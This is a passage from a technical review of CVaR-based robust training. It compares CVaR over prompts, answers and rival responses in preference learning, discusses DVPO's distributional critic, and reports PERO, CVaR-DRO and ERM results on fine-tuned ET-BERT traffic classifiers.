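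Suppose there are two equally common prompts. On the first, nine answers in ten have a loss of 0 and the tenth has a loss of 10. On the second, every answer has a loss of 3. The average losses are 1 and 3, and at α = 0.2 the possible objectives are:

| The tail consists of | Objective | Where the extra weight goes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3.0 | All answers to the second prompt |
| Answers, separately for each prompt | 4.0 | The bad answer to the first prompt |
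| All prompt–answer pairs together | 4.75 | The bad answer first, then the second prompt |

CVaR over prompts gives no extra weight to a prompt whose answers are fine on average, even if one in ten is disastrous. It is similar to marginal DRO, with answers in place of labels. CVaR over answers does put more weight on the disastrous answer, but it never moves weight from one prompt to another, so it does not protect a neglected kind of user.

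Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, distinguish four places where preference training can be cautious: prompts, pairs of responses, groups such as annotators, and the rival responses that an answer has to beat. In their analysis, caution about prompts or response pairs affects how training proceeds but not the ideal solution. They assume the model can choose its behaviour on each prompt separately, so the weights on the prompts don't change that solution. Much the same is true of classifiers large enough to fit every training example.

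Horwitz and colleagues apply a family of risk measures that includes CVaR to the rival responses, where caution changes the solution. Suppose one answer has an even chance against every rival, while another always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Both win half the time. But if the loss is the probability of losing, the first has a CVaR of 0.5 over the worst half of rivals (α = 0.5), and the second has a CVaR of 1. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety scores with no significant fall in overall win rate. This improvement concerns unreliable outcomes and is not evidence about CVaR over prompts.

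*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DoRA's) also deals with outcomes. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will receive. DVPO's critic predicts a whole distribution of rewards at each token. One of the eight terms in its loss resembles CVaR, and penalises the critic when the average of its lowest predictions differs from the target. The language model itself still learns from the mean of the distribution, so DVPO does not minimise CVaR.

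With noisy rewards on dialogue tasks, DVPO averaged 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for PPO, a standard method, and 28.8% for GRPO, which collapsed. The baseline scored 86.3%, so on these tasks DVPO mostly avoided the drop in accuracy seen with the other two methods. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.6% across science and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 34.6% for the base model. The loss has eight terms, so these gains cannot be attributed specifically to the one that resembles CVaR.

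### CVaR and ERM on the same pretrained model

Du, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PERO*, provide the direct comparison that the language-model studies lack. They fine-tuned ET-BERT, a network pretrained on encrypted internet traffic, to recognise which application or service produced the traffic, or whether it was malicious. They write α = 0.9 for the worst tenth, which is α = 0.1 here. Like all the language-model results above, theirs come from benchmark data and not from a system in use. Overall test accuracy was:

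| Data set | ERM | CVaR-DRO | Group DRO | PERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USTC-TFC | 96.99% | 98.08% | 96.75% | 98.23% |
| ISCX-VPN-Service | 97.68% | 98.22% | 96.98% | 98.60% |
| ISCX-VPN-App | 98.08% | 98.78% | 98.16% | 98.79% |

CVaR-DRO made 23% to 36% fewer errors than ERM, while group DRO was worse than ERM on two of the three data sets. CVaR-DRO doesn't usually improve average performance. It may have done so here partly because, before each update, it ran the network on a larger pool of examples than ERM did and trained on the hardest of them.

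The accuracy figures for the tail contain almost no new information, although the differences there look much larger. On USTC-TFC, ERM classified 69.9% of its worst tenth correctly and CVaR-DRO 80.8%. If all of a model's errors fall in that tenth, its error rate there is ten times its overall error rate, by the formula for zero-one loss. ERM's overall error rate was 3.01%, which gives 30.1% errors and 69.9% accuracy in the worst tenth.

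The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the researchers averaged it over the classes. It depends on how the errors are distributed among the classes. On the worst tenth of USTC-TFC, it was 31.3% for ERM and 75.7% for CVaR-DRO, so ERM's errors there lowered the scores of some classes far more. But each model has its own worst tenth, so the two scores are computed on different sets of examples.

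On ISCX-VPN-Service, screening the larger pool raised the time per step from 0.86 seconds for ERM to 1.57 seconds for CVaR-DRO, and memory use from 11.6 to 26.2 gigabytes. Du and colleagues designed PERO to avoid this overhead. A small second network learns to predict the large network's loss on each example, and the large network then trains only on the examples with the highest predicted losses. PERO took 0.83 seconds per step and 11.8 gigabytes. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the true losses, but PERO was slightly more accurate than CVaR-DRO on all three data sets.

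One possible reason is that the small network is given the input but not the label. Such a network, trained to minimise squared error, learns the average loss for each kind of input, which is the conditional risk from marginal DRO. It cannot pick out an example just because its label is wrong, so some of PERO's accuracy may come from searching a narrower set than CVaR-DRO does.
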